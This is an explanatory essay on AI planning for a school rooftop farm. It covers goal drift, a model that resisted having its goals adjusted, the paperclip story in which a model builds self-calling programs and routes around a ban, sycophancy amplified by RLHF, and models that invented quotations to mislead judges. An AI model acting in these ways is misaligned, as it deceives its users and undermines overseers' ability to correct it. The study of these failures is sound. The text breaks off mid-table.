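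The reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that decided its answer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model sometimes argued for whichever answer the prompt had hinted at, without mentioning the hint. They tried similar prompts on GPT-4 and did not see the effect, and they add that an agent's prompts would not contain such hints. But a kitchen manager could easily include one by writing, "I'm leaning towards growing in water instead of soil, but what do you think?"

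Some people doubt that GPT-4's good behaviour is real. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett concedes that the model could be lying about its motives, or predicting human morality without caring about it. He thinks it more plausible that good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations, much as one would expect of a person. He also accepts that this does not show systems smarter than people will be easy to align.

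#### A test of steering

Evidence on this question has to come from what a system does. In *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments* (2023), Wentworth discusses a conversation in which a user types that they need to shut the AI down to adjust its goals, and the model replies that it will not resist. Some people took this as evidence that the model accepts correction. Wentworth points out that nobody tried to shut the model down, which a user would do by pressing a reset button, so the conversation doesn't show how the system would respond to a real attempt.

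Wentworth describes a better test. The experimenter builds an agent around the model, tells it to be obedient and accept correction, gives it a goal and lets it run for a while. The experimenter then pauses the agent and adds a line to its stored observations stating that the user is trying to shut it down. If the agent's next plan allows the shutdown and it carries out that plan, this is real evidence, but only about that agent. He also warns that the most worrying problems may not be visible in behaviour at all.

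The school could run a version of this test on a simulated roof. If asked whether it would take water from the neighbours' well, the model will almost certainly give a reassuring answer. The school would learn more by pausing the agent in a dry week, telling it that the tank is nearly empty and that it controls a valve to the well, and seeing which commands it sends.

One reader's later review, on the same page, reports a small test of whether Claude models could predict another Claude model's behaviour. In experiments from 2024, that model had resisted having its goals adjusted. The reviewer gave two Claude models a partly blanked-out summary of the study and asked them to predict the result. One predicted it correctly, and the other wrongly expected the model to keep to its safe behaviour. Each model was tried only once, so the test is little evidence of how often such predictions fail,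 but a developer who had relied on the wrong prediction would have missed the problem.

#### When an agent rereads its goal

An agent can follow a written goal properly at first and stop following it later. A good agent has to think about its goals. If it is told to fit a water filter and the shop has none, it should ask what the filter is for and look for another way to keep the water clean. The same habit could lead it to ask what its main goal is for, and this reasoning has no built-in stopping point.

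Suppose the manager has written "Keep the beds productive". After a bad summer, the agent reasons that productive beds need good seed and that the school will want salad for years, so it should let this term's lettuce flower and set seed. Each step is reasonable, but the kitchen gets nothing until Christmas. A commenter on *Natural language alignment* expects a similar problem on a much larger scale, where an advanced system with the goal of helping humans flourish might eventually decide that some AI systems count as human.

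Developers train models very heavily to follow instructions, so an agent is unlikely to reason itself out of following them altogether. A program can also repeat the user's goal in every prompt so that the agent doesn't forget the wording. But the agent's interpretation of those words can still change. If it stores its own conclusions, what it decides this month will affect how it reads "productive" next month. Little research has directly examined how often this happens over long periods, so it is better to treat it as something to test for than as a known defect. The simplest precaution is for the agent to report any change in how it reads the goal and wait for the manager's approval before acting on it.

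### What happens when the search is hard

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a forum story from 2022, describes how a model that understands the goal and has no aims of its own could still be dangerous. In the story, a user asks a very capable text predictor with no wants, memory or plans for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that would prompt the model for ideas, prompt it for code to carry out each idea, and run all the code.

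The user in the story doesn't run the program, but the author imagines what might have happened otherwise. Copies of the program might have rewritten and coordinated one another until they formed a powerful agent. When the user forbids the model to call itself, it suggests using a different model. The model has no goal of becoming an agent. It searches for effective answers, and a program that tries many things at once is one of them. The author concludes that the danger lies in very strong optimisation, and that an agent is only one means of carrying it out.

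This is a thought experiment, and its ending depends on untested code repeatedly working by luck. A critic commenting on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* says it presents elaborate explanations of a high-level intuition as an argument. The critic also disagrees that a system's power to optimise is unrelated to how much of an agent it is. The criticism is fair for the swarm of programs, but the early part of the story assumes only that "a better way" can lead to a kind of plan the user had not considered.

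Yudkowsky's story helps to explain why. "Get my mother out of the building" sounds safe because people never consider the plans they would reject outright, such as blowing up the building. The same is true of "Find the cheapest way to grow 20 kg of salad a week". A first answer will probably resemble what people usually do, with second-hand tanks and donated seed. If the manager keeps asking for something cheaper, the model runs out of ordinary ways to save money, and the limits the manager never stated matter much more. The remaining plans often save money by burdening other people, for example pupils who do unpaid work during lessons or neighbours whose well runs low.

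A defender of the search premise can answer that these plans do not satisfy the request as people ordinarily mean it, so a model searching for plans that fit the full meaning will discard them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest having a second model grade each plan for effectiveness and danger, and stop the agent if a plan fails.

Any judge makes some mistakes, and a hard search finds them. The table uses invented figures for a judge that accepts every good plan and wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ones. It compares an easy target, which one plan in ten meets, with a demanding one, which one plan in 10,000 meets.

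| | Easy target | Demanding target |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that the model considers | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Good plans among them | 100 | 100 |
| Bad plans that the judge accepts | 9 | about 10,000 |
| Chance that an accepted plan is bad | 8% | 99% |

The judge is equally accurate in both columns. With the demanding target, good plans are so rare that the judge's few mistakes outnumber them. If a second judge had the same error rate and its mistakes were independent of the first judge's, it would cut the 10,000 bad plans to about 100 and the chance of a bad plan to about half. But two language models trained on similar text would probably share many mistakes.

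An amateur experiment from January 2023 shows that such checks are promising but can be flimsy. In *Optimality is the tiger, and annoying the user is its teeth*, a user tried to get ChatGPT to act out the paperclip story. ChatGPT wrote a program that would ask another copy of the model whether the plan was legal before continuing. The user had not mentioned the law, so this is a small piece of evidence that the model understood the request. But the check was a poor safeguard because the program stopped only if the reply was exactly "No", so "No, this would be fraud" would have let the plan through. A commenter also questioned whether laws written for people would apply to an AI's actions. The user needed several attempts to get this result, and the program did not work properly. Today's models write far better code, but the check still depends on what the program asks the judging model and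 what it does with the answer.

Relying on a model's understanding of a request to guide a search is much safer for some uses than for others. A manager who asks for one plan gets something close to what people usually write, and the model's rare mistakes in judging plans hardly matter. A program that generates a million designs and keeps the cheapest, or an agent that tries one action after another until a number goes up, is much more likely to settle on a result that the model misjudges.

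### Stated and unstated limits in practice

AM-Bench, the set of computer tasks described earlier, is better evidence about steering than a conversation with GPT-4 because it recorded what recent agents did. When their instructions were complete, the agents kept to the constraints in nearly 99% of runs, which supports the steering premise for ordinary work.

When the instructions left a rule out, the agents in AM-Bench usually broke it. This counts against the strong form of the comprehension claim, since the agents did not infer the missing limits, though some would have been hard for anyone to guess. The benchmark provides little evidence about the search premise, because its agents only had to finish a job, not find the best of thousands of ways to do it.

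Even an agent that nearly always keeps to the limits it knows about can cause trouble if it runs for months. Suppose the agent on the school roof makes 100 decisions a day and oversteps those limits in one out of 10,000. It would overstep them three or four times a year.

The manager can therefore enforce the most important limits by restricting what the agent can do. An agent with no control over the valve to the neighbours' well cannot open that valve, however it interprets its goal. A $200 weekly limit on its payment card caps the damage from a bad order. Most of the other requirements, such as growing salad that pupils want to eat, can't be enforced this way, so the school still depends on how the model interprets the request.

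## What makes a plan valid, and how well models produce one

A model can read the school's goal correctly, keep to it, and still write a plan that nobody could carry out. Research on automated planning defines this failure exactly, so a program can check a plan for it step by step.

### States, actions and goals

Planning researchers describe the world at a given moment as a *state*, a list of the facts that are true then. An *action* has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. In the notation of Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, a planning problem is

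P = ⟨D, I, G⟩

where I is the starting state, G is the set of facts that must be true at the end, and D is the domain, which lists the possible facts and actions. Taking an action changes the state in a fixed way:

new state = old state − facts the action makes false + facts it makes true

Here is a plan for the school roof. At the start, an engineer has approved the design and the roof is clear. The goal is to have lettuce growing there.

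| Step | Needs | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strengthen the roof | design approved | roof can bear the beds | – |
| 2. Install beds and tanks | roof can bear the beds | beds in place | roof clear |
| 3. Fill the tanks | beds in place | tanks full | – |
| 4. Start the pumps | tanks full, power on the roof | water circulating | – |
| 5. Plant the lettuce | water circulating | lettuce growing | – |

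The order looks sensible, and the first three steps can be carried out. The fourth needs power on the roof, but there was none at the start and no earlier step supplies it. The school would find this out after building the beds, filling the tanks and spending most of the money.

The plan also needs a step for laying a power cable. Suppose this step requires a clear roof and the grid company's permission. Laying the cable just before starting the pumps would fail, because the beds already cover the roof by then. A working plan applies for permission and lays the cable before the beds arrive, which makes seven steps in all.

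A plan is *executable* if the preconditions of every action hold when its turn comes. Strengthening the roof and then going home is executable, but it doesn't produce any lettuce. A *valid* plan is executable and also ends in a state that meets the goal. A *least-cost* plan is a valid plan that costs no more than any other valid plan, and it need not be the shortest. If the school put a solar panel and a battery on the stair tower, it would need no permission from the grid company and could finish in six steps. But if the panel and battery cost $2,600 and the cable and permit cost $900, the seven-step plan is cheaper.

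A program checks that a plan is valid by going through the steps once and updating the list of facts. Finding a valid plan can take far longer. With ten possible actions at each point, there are ten million sequences of seven steps and 10²⁰ of twenty. To show that a plan is optimal, a planner must also rule out every better one. Planning programs avoid most of this work by estimating which actions lead towards the goal, but they still fail on large problems.

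### The case that language models cannot plan

In 2022 and 2023, Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues at Arizona State University began testing language models on problems of this kind. Their main test was Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in which a hand rearranges a few coloured blocks into a given stack. The hand moves one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. The prompt stated all the rules, and a program called VAL checked the models' plans.

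Valmeekam and colleagues found that only about 3% of the plans from three early models, two versions of GPT-3 and BLOOM, were valid. Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues tested GPT-4 in a later paper with the same main title, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 block problems and 15 of 200 problems about moving packages by truck and plane. Of 50 people who each tried one of the block problems, 39 succeeded.

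The researchers then disguised the puzzle by renaming its actions and conditions. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and the hand being empty became "harmony". The rules stayed the same, so the change would not affect an ordinary planning program. GPT-4 solved one of the 600 disguised problems, and none when random strings replaced the names. Kambhampati's *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (2024) describes a small trial with a cash bonus in which all five human participants solved a disguised problem.

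Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 mostly matched problems to familiar text instead of working from the rules. Further training did not help much, since a version of GPT-3 trained on solved block problems still got only 122 of 600 right. The order of the steps was not the only problem, because about 39% of GPT-4's plans missed the goal even when the researchers ignored all preconditions and every effect that makes a fact false.

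If a model works by matching, it should plan an ordinary greenhouse fairly well but make mistakes when a project has an unusual rule, such as the school allowing a crane on its grounds only during the holidays.

Other researchers had reported that language models could plan. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) attributed much of the disagreement to two skills that people often confuse. The first is knowing what actions exist and what each requires. The second is assembling them into a sequence in which no step spoils another. A model that has read thousands of articles about weddings can list what a wedding involves, and a reader who doesn't have to organise one may mistake the list for a working plan. For the school, a model with only the first skill would include the beds, the pumps and the cable, but might schedule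 the cable to be laid after the beds had covered the roof.

### A model that suggests and a program that checks

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed keeping language models in an arrangement called *LLM-Modulo*, in which the model generates plans and other programs accept or reject them.

1. The model receives the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. A set of checkers examines it. For the greenhouse, one might test preconditions, another the budget and another the load on the roof.
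3. If a checker finds a fault, a program turns the fault into a message such as "step 4 needs power on the roof", and the model tries again.
4. The loop ends when every checker accepts the plan.

The proposal relies on *sound* checkers, which never accept a plan that breaks the rules they test. Any plan the loop returns therefore follows those rules, however poor the model's guesses were. But the loop may never return a plan, because the model may never suggest one that passes.

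Valmeekam and colleagues had already tried a simple version. For each type of problem, they took 50 that GPT-4 had failed and gave it VAL's error messages for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 eventually solved 41 of the block problems and 35 of the package problems, usually after three or four rounds. It solved only five of the disguised problems, so the error messages did not make up for the loss of familiar names.

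They also gave GPT-4's faulty plans to a conventional planner that repairs plans. On block problems, the planner needed an average of 8.9 search steps starting from GPT-4's attempt, compared with 15.8 starting from nothing. So a wrong plan can be a useful draft if something reliable corrects it.

In the group's experiments with GPT-4 on a puzzle about colouring the points of a network, letting the model check its own answers made the results worse. GPT-4 was no better at recognising a correct colouring than at producing one, so it sometimes rejected a right answer and then submitted a wrong one. Those experiments are old, and current models may be better at judging their own work, but unlike a sound checker, they cannot guarantee that a plan they accept is valid.

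### Reasoning models

Kambhampati and colleagues had also argued that a language model could not be reasoning its way through hard problems, because it spends the same amount of computation on each token however hard the problem is. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, weakened that argument because it writes long hidden working before it answers, and it can write more for a harder problem. People call such systems *reasoning models*.

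Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested o1-preview within a week of its release. It solved 97.8% of the 600 ordinary block problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. It also solved 52.8% of the problems with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings, on which earlier models had scored close to zero.

o1-preview was less successful on longer problems. It solved 23.6% of 110 problems that had up to 20 blocks and took at least 20 steps. It was also poor at recognising impossible goals, which a school would need it to do if it asked for more salad than its roof could grow. When the researchers altered 100 problems so that no plan could work, o1-preview said so in 27 cases and wrote out a complete plan in 54 others.

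Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all of the ordinary and disguised problems in about a quarter of a second each. The model took at least 40 seconds and cost about 42 cents per problem. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up on the o1 models, concluded that reasoning models could take over suggesting plans in LLM-Modulo, since they were much better at it but still made mistakes.

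### The planning competition

Block problems with five blocks are now far too easy. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) built a much harder test based on the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains so that models could not have seen the answers in training. The largest block problems had 477 blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps.

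Each model received the rules and the problem in PDDL, the formal planning language. It had one attempt and could not use tools. VAL checked the answers. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem on an ordinary processor. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 360.

| | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
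| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a widely used planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, solved 11 more problems than the best conventional planner. That lead, from single attempts, is too small to show that Gemini is the better planner overall, but it does show that the two are comparable. Some of the models' valid plans had several hundred steps, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729.

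Results differed widely between domains, which the totals don't show. In one domain, the task is to make sandwiches and serve them to children at several tables without giving any child something they are allergic to. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 sandwich problems, and the best conventional planner solved 31. In another, where a team of planetary vehicles collects samples and sends back data, the model solved 16 problems and the best conventional planner solved 34. The models did particularly well where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in making one sandwich after another.

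The models still solved fewer problems when the names were random, and GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's working and found that in four of the eight domains it often recognised the disguised puzzle from its structure, so memory of similar puzzles may have helped there. In the other four, which it never recognised, it solved 134 disguised problems, against 141 with ordinary names, so recognition cannot explain most of its performance.

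### Which early claims still hold

These results overturn the claim that language models cannot produce executable plans by themselves. They also contradict the early finding that the choice of model matters little, since scores within OpenAI's series rose from zero to 205. Disguising the names no longer ruins the best model's performance, and long plans are now possible.

When o1-preview appeared, Valmeekam and colleagues described reasoning models as a different kind of system from ordinary language models. One could defend the original claim by saying it concerned the ordinary ones. The distinction matters for understanding why the older models failed, but a kitchen manager who opens a chat assistant today may well be using a reasoning model.

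Language models still can't guarantee a valid plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not produce one for 115 of the 360 problems, and nothing in a language model prevents it from presenting an invalid plan as an answer. The checker VAL caught every invalid plan in this test, but a manager without a checker would have to find the faults some other way.

Another remaining objection is that the models need large clusters of specialised chips and far more energy than conventional planners, which solve many of these problems in seconds on a single processor. Corrêa and colleagues also counted any valid plan as a success, however wasteful. When Gemini 3.1 Pro rearranged blocks, it often put every block on the table and rebuilt the stacks from scratch, which always works but can take many unnecessary moves. Conventional planners are still clearly better when a plan must be as short as possible, which matters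 directly when someone asks for something cheap.

### From competition problems to a farm

The competition tests whether a model can assemble a given set of actions into a sequence, the skill that early models lacked. It does not test whether a model knows which actions a project needs, because the problem file lists every action with its preconditions and effects. Nobody has such a file for the school roof, so a model planning the greenhouse has to supply the list itself from its training, what the manager mentions and anything it can look up.

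In 2023 a model might have put the steps in the wrong order even if it had learned that pumps need power. A current model given the full table for the roof would very probably get seven steps right. The greater danger now is a gap in the table, for instance because the model has no information that this street's electricity supply is already at its limit.

Farms also have features that the competition problems left out. Corrêa and colleagues name planning with time and with quantities as open challenges for later tests. Lettuce takes weeks to grow, seedlings die if they wait too long for a bed, and the tanks hold a limited amount of water. The problems also assumed that every action has exactly the effects in its description, so loading a package always puts it on the truck. On a farm, some of the lettuce may not come up after planting.

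The same caution applies to results from software. An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try again within a minute, often hundreds of times, and a failed attempt usually breaks nothing. The school gets only a few growing seasons a year, and a failed attempt can kill the fish. Finishing a long programming job shows that a model can keep track of many steps, which a farm plan also requires, but not that it can get them right with so few chances to learn from mistakes.

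### Language models and sustainable food

*What Can Large Language Models Do for Sustainable Food?* (2025) tested models on work much closer to the food request. Thomas, Yee and colleagues asked food scientists and chefs what would help them, and chose two design tasks and two prediction tasks from the answers. The six models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, date from 2024 or earlier, so current models might do better.

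#### Improving a product

The first task was to improve plant-based meat. For example, a panel tastes a company's vegetarian bacon and reports that it looks like a dog treat and isn't crisp. A food scientist then designs experiments to fix these faults, such as trying several amounts of rice flour at different cooking temperatures.

Fifteen food scientists and o1-preview each wrote such designs, covering 30 products. Ten of those scientists and five other food scientists then judged the designs without knowing which came from the model. Nobody judged their own work, and the researchers had o1-preview rewrite all the designs in one style so that the wording would not reveal the source.

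The judges estimated that working with the model would save 45% of the time needed to plan the experiments, compared with 22% for working with the other human expert. They also rated the model's designs as more specific. The model also scored higher on average for accuracy and for spotting things the judge had missed, but those differences could have been due to chance.

The 45% is an estimate by people who had read a page of suggestions. Nobody timed them at work or ran the experiments to see whether the bacon improved. The result is good evidence that experts found the model's ideas a useful starting point, but much weaker evidence that the ideas would work.

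#### Predicting what people will like

Two tasks tested whether a model can predict taste. In one, models read the ingredients and nutrition labels of two plant-based products and predicted which one a panel had found meatier, saltier or better overall. The best model, o1-preview, was right 64% of the time. A simple rule did slightly better at 67%. It assumed, for example, that the product with more protein would taste meatier.

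In the other, models saw two online recipes with similar ingredients and had to pick the one with the higher ratings. GPT-4o did best, again with 64% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also tended to favour meat dishes more than the human raters did. A meal planner with that bias would underestimate how much pupils like meatless dishes such as lentil stew.

#### Designing a menu

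The remaining task combined several aims, as the food request does. Each model received a restaurant menu of 36 popular dishes and had to rewrite it to cut emissions from the food people chose by at least 75%. Customers had to be as satisfied as before, and cost, nutrition, preparation time and animal welfare could not get worse. The model could use only ingredients from the original menu and a few vegetarian additions such as tofu and lentils.

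The models that followed the format removed all the meat. This easily met the emissions target, but the intended customers were Americans who eat meat, and a group of them liked the result much less.

Thomas and colleagues then divided the work between the model and an *optimiser*, a program that searches for the best combination of options under fixed limits.

1. The model wrote 20 new vegetarian or vegan dishes, which joined the 36 originals in a pool of 56.
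2. The model rated each dish from 1 to 10 for how much American meat-eaters would like it.
3. The optimiser chose 36 dishes from the pool.

If *x* is 1 for a dish on the new menu and 0 for a dish left off, and *p* is the model's rating, the optimiser solved

maximise: sum of *p* × *x* + a bonus for variety

subject to: expected emissions ≤ 25% of the original menu's, expected harm to animals no greater than before, and exactly 36 dishes

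The calculation of expected emissions assumed that people order highly rated dishes more often. An unpopular beef dish therefore adds little to the total, and the menu can keep some meat. There are nearly 800 trillion ways to choose 36 dishes from 56, so the task calls for a search program rather than a person or a language model writing the menu.

The researchers showed the menus to 552 people online, about 50 for each version, and asked them to choose a dish and rate their satisfaction with the choices. The table shows the main results, with emissions in kilograms of CO₂e per kilogram of food chosen.

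| Menu | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Emissions | Chose a vegetarian or vegan dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.40 | 44.9 | 20% |
| Original without beef | 7.74 | 21.7 | 24% |
| o1-preview alone | 6.51 | 9.6 | 100% |
| o1-preview with the optimiser | 8.44 | 8.7 | 54% |
| The same, with plain lists of ingredients | 7.48 | 11.1 | 36% |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Thomas and colleagues estimated that emissions fell by 79%, with no significant change in satisfaction. The optimiser kept 18 of the original dishes and added 18 new ones. So o1-preview could invent dishes that people wanted but did badly at choosing a set that balanced the aims.

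In the last row, the researchers replaced o1-preview's appetising descriptions with lists of ingredients. Satisfaction fell by about a point and fewer people chose the vegetarian dishes, so part of the gain came from the descriptions. With the optimiser, the other four models' menus also scored below the original menu on satisfaction, with averages between 7.3 and 7.8, but they still cut emissions by about three-quarters or more.

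An optimiser depends on the numbers it receives. Thomas and colleagues worked out a limit on the damage for a simplified case in which the only rule is the number of dishes. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and each one is wrong by at most ε. The optimiser may choose a dish that the model rated ε too high over one it rated ε too low, so it loses at most 2ε for each place on the menu. Leaving variety aside, the total loss for *K* dishes is at most

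2 × *K* × ε

If a menu has 36 dishes and each rating is within 0.1 of the truth, the menu's total appeal is at most 7.2 below the best possible, out of a maximum of 36. The gap would usually be smaller, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

The experiment was also simpler than real life. People chose from descriptions and received no food, so they had no chance to dislike the taste. Each dish's emissions figure came from its first ingredient alone. Although the prompt included an instruction not to raise costs, the optimiser had no cost limit. We can therefore learn a good deal from the study about making a menu greener, but very little about keeping it cheap. A school would need a cost limit, which Thomas and colleagues note would be easy to add.

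### When the checker's description of the world is wrong

VAL and the menu optimiser were both reliable, in the sense that they applied their rules without error. Their results were only as good as the rules. A sound checker establishes that

if the description of the world is correct, the plan is valid

and it has no way to test the first half of that sentence. If somebody had left "power on the roof" out of the table at the start of this section, the checker would have accepted the five-step plan. The pumps would have been just as dead.

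Such gaps are likely in a long description. Suppose the full greenhouse plan depends on 50 preconditions and effects, and each has an independent 98% chance of being written down correctly. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Not every error would matter, but the checker cannot identify the ones that do.

A faulty measure can also allow a bad plan to pass, as happened with the limit that ignored the nursery's emissions. The menu study counted only each dish's first ingredient, so an optimiser could have appeared to meet its emissions target by choosing lentil stews that contained beef.

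Kambhampati and colleagues point out that somebody has to write the checker or simulator. They suggest that a language model could draft the description of the world and people could correct it, which would save a great deal of work. If the same model also writes the plan and doesn't know about the limit on the street's electricity supply, it will leave the limit out of both the plan and the description, and the checker won't catch the omission. The missing fact has to come from another source, such as the grid company, an electrician or the bill from the last time the school asked for more power.

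A program can add up the budget, compare the weight of wet soil with the engineer's figure and confirm that the permit comes before the cable, but it can't check whether the pupils will enjoy the salad. Kambhampati and colleagues make a similar point about essays, which have no formal test of quality, so it is hard to say whether a model has improved its draft by criticizing it.

A partial checker is still useful to the manager. The reader of a long plan has to judge everything at once, but the table behind it consists of short claims that different people can confirm. The electrician can see that the row about the pumps is wrong without knowing anything about lettuce.

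## Why a convincing plan can fail

Most plans from a chat assistant are a few pages of prose without a table of preconditions, and the kitchen manager has to decide whether to believe them. A plan is *plausible* if a reader judges it likely to work, so the same plan for the school roof could convince the manager and alarm an electrician. Whether the plan *succeeds* doesn't depend on either reader's judgment.

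People tend to give a plausible plan the benefit of the doubt, even when it is impossible to carry out. Valmeekam and colleagues noticed this in early studies of language models that planned household tasks, where nobody had an agreed description of the world to check the plans against. Plausibility and success do often go together, since leaving out something obvious, such as water, makes a plan less convincing as well as less likely to work.

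A plan for the roof can read well and still fail for several reasons.

- It omits a step. Volunteers cut the lettuce on Friday afternoon, and the plan provides no refrigerator to keep it until Monday's lunch.
- It contains a wrong fact. The expected yield comes from heated greenhouses in another country.
- Other people react to it. The farmer who used to sell salad to the school drops it from his delivery route when its orders shrink, so the kitchen has nobody to call when a heatwave ruins the crop.
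- It works only on a small scale. One bed can live on compost from the kitchen's own scraps, but 40 square metres of beds need more compost than the kitchen can make.

A careful reader can catch the wrong fact by looking up the yield. The other faults are harder to spot because every sentence in the plan may be true.

### Choosing the best-looking plan

Suppose each plan has a true value *V*. The average plan has a value of 0, and the variance, a measure of how widely the values spread, is 1. The reader can't see *V* and gives the plan a score

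*S* = *V* + error

where the error averages 0, has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to *V*. If the values and the errors both follow a bell curve, then

expected *V* for a plan with score *S* = *S* × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = *S* ÷ 2

The variance of the scores is 2, and only half of it comes from real differences between plans, so on average half of any high score is the reader's error. A plan that scores 2 is worth 1 on average and has an 8% chance of being worse than the average plan.

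This reader is unbiased, because the errors cancel out over all plans. The overestimate appears only when somebody picks a plan for its high score, and it grows with the number of plans compared.

| Plans compared | Score of the best-looking plan | Its true value | True value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

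All the figures are averages. Comparing more plans still helps because the winner's true value keeps rising, but the gap between its score and its true value rises just as fast. A manager who asks a model for 1,000 designs and builds the most impressive one should expect a better greenhouse than the first design would have given, but also a bigger disappointment. Readers who judge plans less accurately make worse choices. If the error variance were 4, a plan with a score of 2 would have an average true value of only 0.4.

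Bell curves also make large errors very rare, which makes the method look better than it is. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 earns top marks whatever its value, perhaps because it cites trial results that the model invented. A set of ten plans has a 1% chance of including one like this. A set of 10,000 will almost certainly include one, and it will win. The winner's expected value then falls back to nearly 0, the same as for a plan picked at random.

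### Training on approval

Developers make a similar selection before any user types a request. Training a model on people's ratings makes it more likely to produce the kinds of answers raters liked, including those they liked for bad reasons.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a flaw more common. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT. The flaw they studied is *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. In their idealised version of training, each possible answer changes in probability as follows:

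new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The number β sets how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards. Suppose the manager wrongly believes that beds on a roof need no engineer, and the model agrees in 20% of its answers before training on ratings. If agreeing scores one point more than correcting the manager, training raises that share to 40% when β is 1 and to 83% when β is 3. If agreeing scores one point less, the share falls to 8% when β is 1. Training on ratings therefore makes the model agree more often only if agreeing is rated higher than correcting the manager.

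The same condition applies when a program generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest rating. If agreeing answers always get the best ratings, the answer chosen from ten will agree with the manager 89% of the time. There is almost no effect for a model that almost always gives the correction to begin with. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that the models' behaviour shifted in every set-up they tested.

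#### A disputed experiment

For some time, the best-known evidence that such training makes models misleading came from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then paid people to judge whether the answers were right, and paid them more for correct judgements. The judges had three minutes for a story and ten for a program.

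| | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from general ratings | 9.4 points | 47% | 70% |
| Stories, reward from ratings of this task | 6.0 points | 41% | 65% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 30% | 48% |

The answers barely became more correct. The trained models used invented or selective quotations to defend wrong answers about stories. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test the judges thought of.

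In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in the experiment. The code had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, well over 80% of the questions became impossible to answer. The reward model never received the stories, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. When they corrected these faults in one of the three set-ups and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human judges. They still think that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but they consider the reported effects inflated.

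In a reply on the forum page *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, members of the original team say that cutting long texts is common practice. They say they deliberately hid the stories from the reward model to imitate a judge with no time to read them.

The critics have the stronger argument about the stories, because an experiment in which the model usually can't find the right answer reveals little about ordinary training. The result for programs is weakened less, since the cuts affected about 30% of the tasks, though the critics did not rerun that experiment. Still, the faulty set-up resembles how people would rate a plan for the school, since they would judge the text without seeing the roof.

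#### Persuasion and accuracy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained some models to persuade. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people, 19 models argued about 707 political issues, and the researchers checked over 466,000 of the models' claims. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing the prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also lowered accuracy. Most developers don't train assistants to win political arguments, so the result is a warning about what the pursuit of approval can do, but it doesn't measure how misleading a farm plan is likely to be.

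People might learn which assistants to trust if they find out whether the advice was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five difficult reasoning questions with a language model. The model argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Those who got no feedback could not tell the two apart, and followed the reliable model 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Flattery was the tactic most often associated with successful persuasion. A user who asks for a farm plan gets feedback only months later, and gets none if they never build the farm.

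### Research ideas before and after the work

Measuring how far readers overrate a plan requires carrying it out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) did this with ideas for research on language models. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet above ideas from human researchers. The new study tested whether the system's advantage would remain after the ideas were carried out.

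The team gave each of 43 experienced researchers one idea, chosen at random within topics the researcher had picked. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from the model, and nobody told the researchers which kind they had. Each researcher spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the data but not the method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. All scores run from 1 to 10.

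| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
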